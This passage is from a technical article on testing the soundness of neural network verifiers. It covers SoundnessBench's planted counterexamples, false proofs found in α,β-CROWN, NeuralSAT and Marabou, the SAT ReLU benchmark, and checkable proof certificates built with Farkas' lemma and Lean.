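2. Train the network to misclassify that point, but only by a small margin, so that the error doesn't attract attacks.
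3. At the same time, train the network to resist PGD attacks everywhere else, using the attack points from the last 300 rounds of training.
4. Discard any planted counterexample that much stronger attacks can still find.

The benchmark contains 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In the two networks that Zhou, Shen and colleagues examined, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary, which helps explain why attacks miss them. The benchmark also includes ordinary problems, so that developers can't assume every answer is "violated".

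The tests exposed false proofs by three tools. When splitting neurons, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both gave false proofs for 10 of the 20 problems on networks with average pooling, a layer that averages small patches of an image. A bug in auto_LiRPA, which both tools use, caused these errors and has since been fixed. The code was written for neighbouring patches that neither overlap nor leave gaps, and it returned wrong bounds without warning for any others. Agreement between two tools is therefore weak evidence that a proof is correct if they share code.

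The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, 10 on a network with tanh activations and 19 on vision transformers. Its developers suspect a fault in how Marabou works with the solver Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported every instance of the transformer benchmark as proved, and the organisers later found this result unsound. This error is another reason for caution about ACT's transformer proofs in 2026.

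PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but neither could run the transformers. The tests can reveal bugs only in the kinds of layers they contain, so passing them doesn't prove that a verifier is sound.

The 2026 competition used a new SoundnessBench with 60 problems on two networks. The strongest tools now find most of the hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck 39, while PyRAT found 7 and CORA none. Five tools each proved 14 properties.

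Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built the SAT ReLU benchmark by encoding 3-SAT formulas as neural networks, using 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so the correct answers are known. Unlike benchmarks built by hiding counterexamples, SAT ReLU also includes properties known to be true, so it can expose a tool that wrongly reports a violation.

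SAT ReLU is also a severe test of rounding. The network's second output is zero when every input is exactly 0 or 1 and positive otherwise, and a counterexample must bring it down to zero. If rounding raises a verifier's lower bound on that output from 0 to 0.00000001, the verifier will report that no counterexample exists, even if one does. Such errors could explain some of the penalties on SAT ReLU, but the published counts do not show what caused them.

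### Proofs that another program can check

A user can have a verifier output a proof that a much simpler program can check, rather than trusting the verifier. If the verifier searches by splitting neurons, the proof is a tree. Each branch fixes some neurons as on or off, and each leaf needs a certificate that its case contains no counterexample.

The usual certificate comes from Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities. If a list of them has no solution, we can multiply each by a suitable non-negative number and add them up to get an obvious contradiction, such as 1.2 ≤ 1. In the running example at ε = 0.5, a counterexample needs h1 + h2 ≥ 1.2, and three leaves are enough:

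| Leaf | What the network gives | Inequalities to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 off | h1 + h2 ≤ ½·x1 − ½·x2 + ½ | ½ × (x1 ≤ 0.5) and ½ × (−x2 ≤ 0.5) | h1 + h2 ≤ 1 |
| h1 on, h2 off | h1 + h2 = x1 + x2 | 1 × (x1 ≤ 0.5) and 1 × (x2 ≤ 0.5) | h1 + h2 ≤ 1 |
| both on | h1 + h2 = 2·x1 | 2 × (x1 ≤ 0.5) | h1 + h2 ≤ 1 |

The checker confirms that the leaves cover every case, that each inequality follows from the network and the ball, and that the sums are correct. Its checks don't depend on how the verifier found the tree or the multipliers. It can also use fractions instead of floating-point numbers, which avoids rounding errors.

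Marabou's version, which Isac, Barrett and colleagues added in 2022, takes the multipliers from the simplex method. When simplex finds that it can't bring a variable back within its bounds, the equation that rules this out already contains the multipliers. Marabou also records how it tightened each neuron's bounds, because later steps depend on the tightened bounds. Isac and colleagues reported that this added little to the running time on the ACAS Xu networks.

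Proofs can be large. Reluplex needed about 1.5 million splits for property 1 of ACAS Xu, so a proof would have about as many leaves. Storing one eight-byte multiplier per leaf for each of the network's 305 neuron equations would take about 3.7 GB. NeuralSAT uses a proof format that stores only the tree of assumptions about which neurons are on or off. This makes the proof much smaller, but the checker has to solve every leaf again.

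The checker itself can contain bugs. Marabou's first checker was an ordinary C++ program. Desmartin and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a system for proving programs correct, and proved that it accepts only valid proofs.

Newer work uses Lean, a language in which a small core program checks every step of a mathematical proof. *TorchLean* (2026) defines a network once in Lean and checks certificates from outside tools against that definition. The verifier *ny* writes certificates with exact fractions for a separate checker, but only for fully connected ReLU networks with at most 8,192 hidden neurons. On SAT ReLU, alabsystems reports that a Lean checker confirmed all 50 of the tool's "no counterexample" answers. Those proofs show that the Boolean formulas have no solution, so the translation from network to formula needs separate justification.

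*ny* switches certificates off in competition mode so that it can solve more problems. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal of the competition is to require proofs for "no counterexample" answers.

A checked proof rules out wrong certificates caused by bugs in the verifier and, if the checker uses exact arithmetic, those caused by the verifier's rounding. It doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network or differences between the deployed model and the checked one. Even *TorchLean*, which uses one definition for running and verifying a network, does not treat the fast code that performs the calculations as verified.
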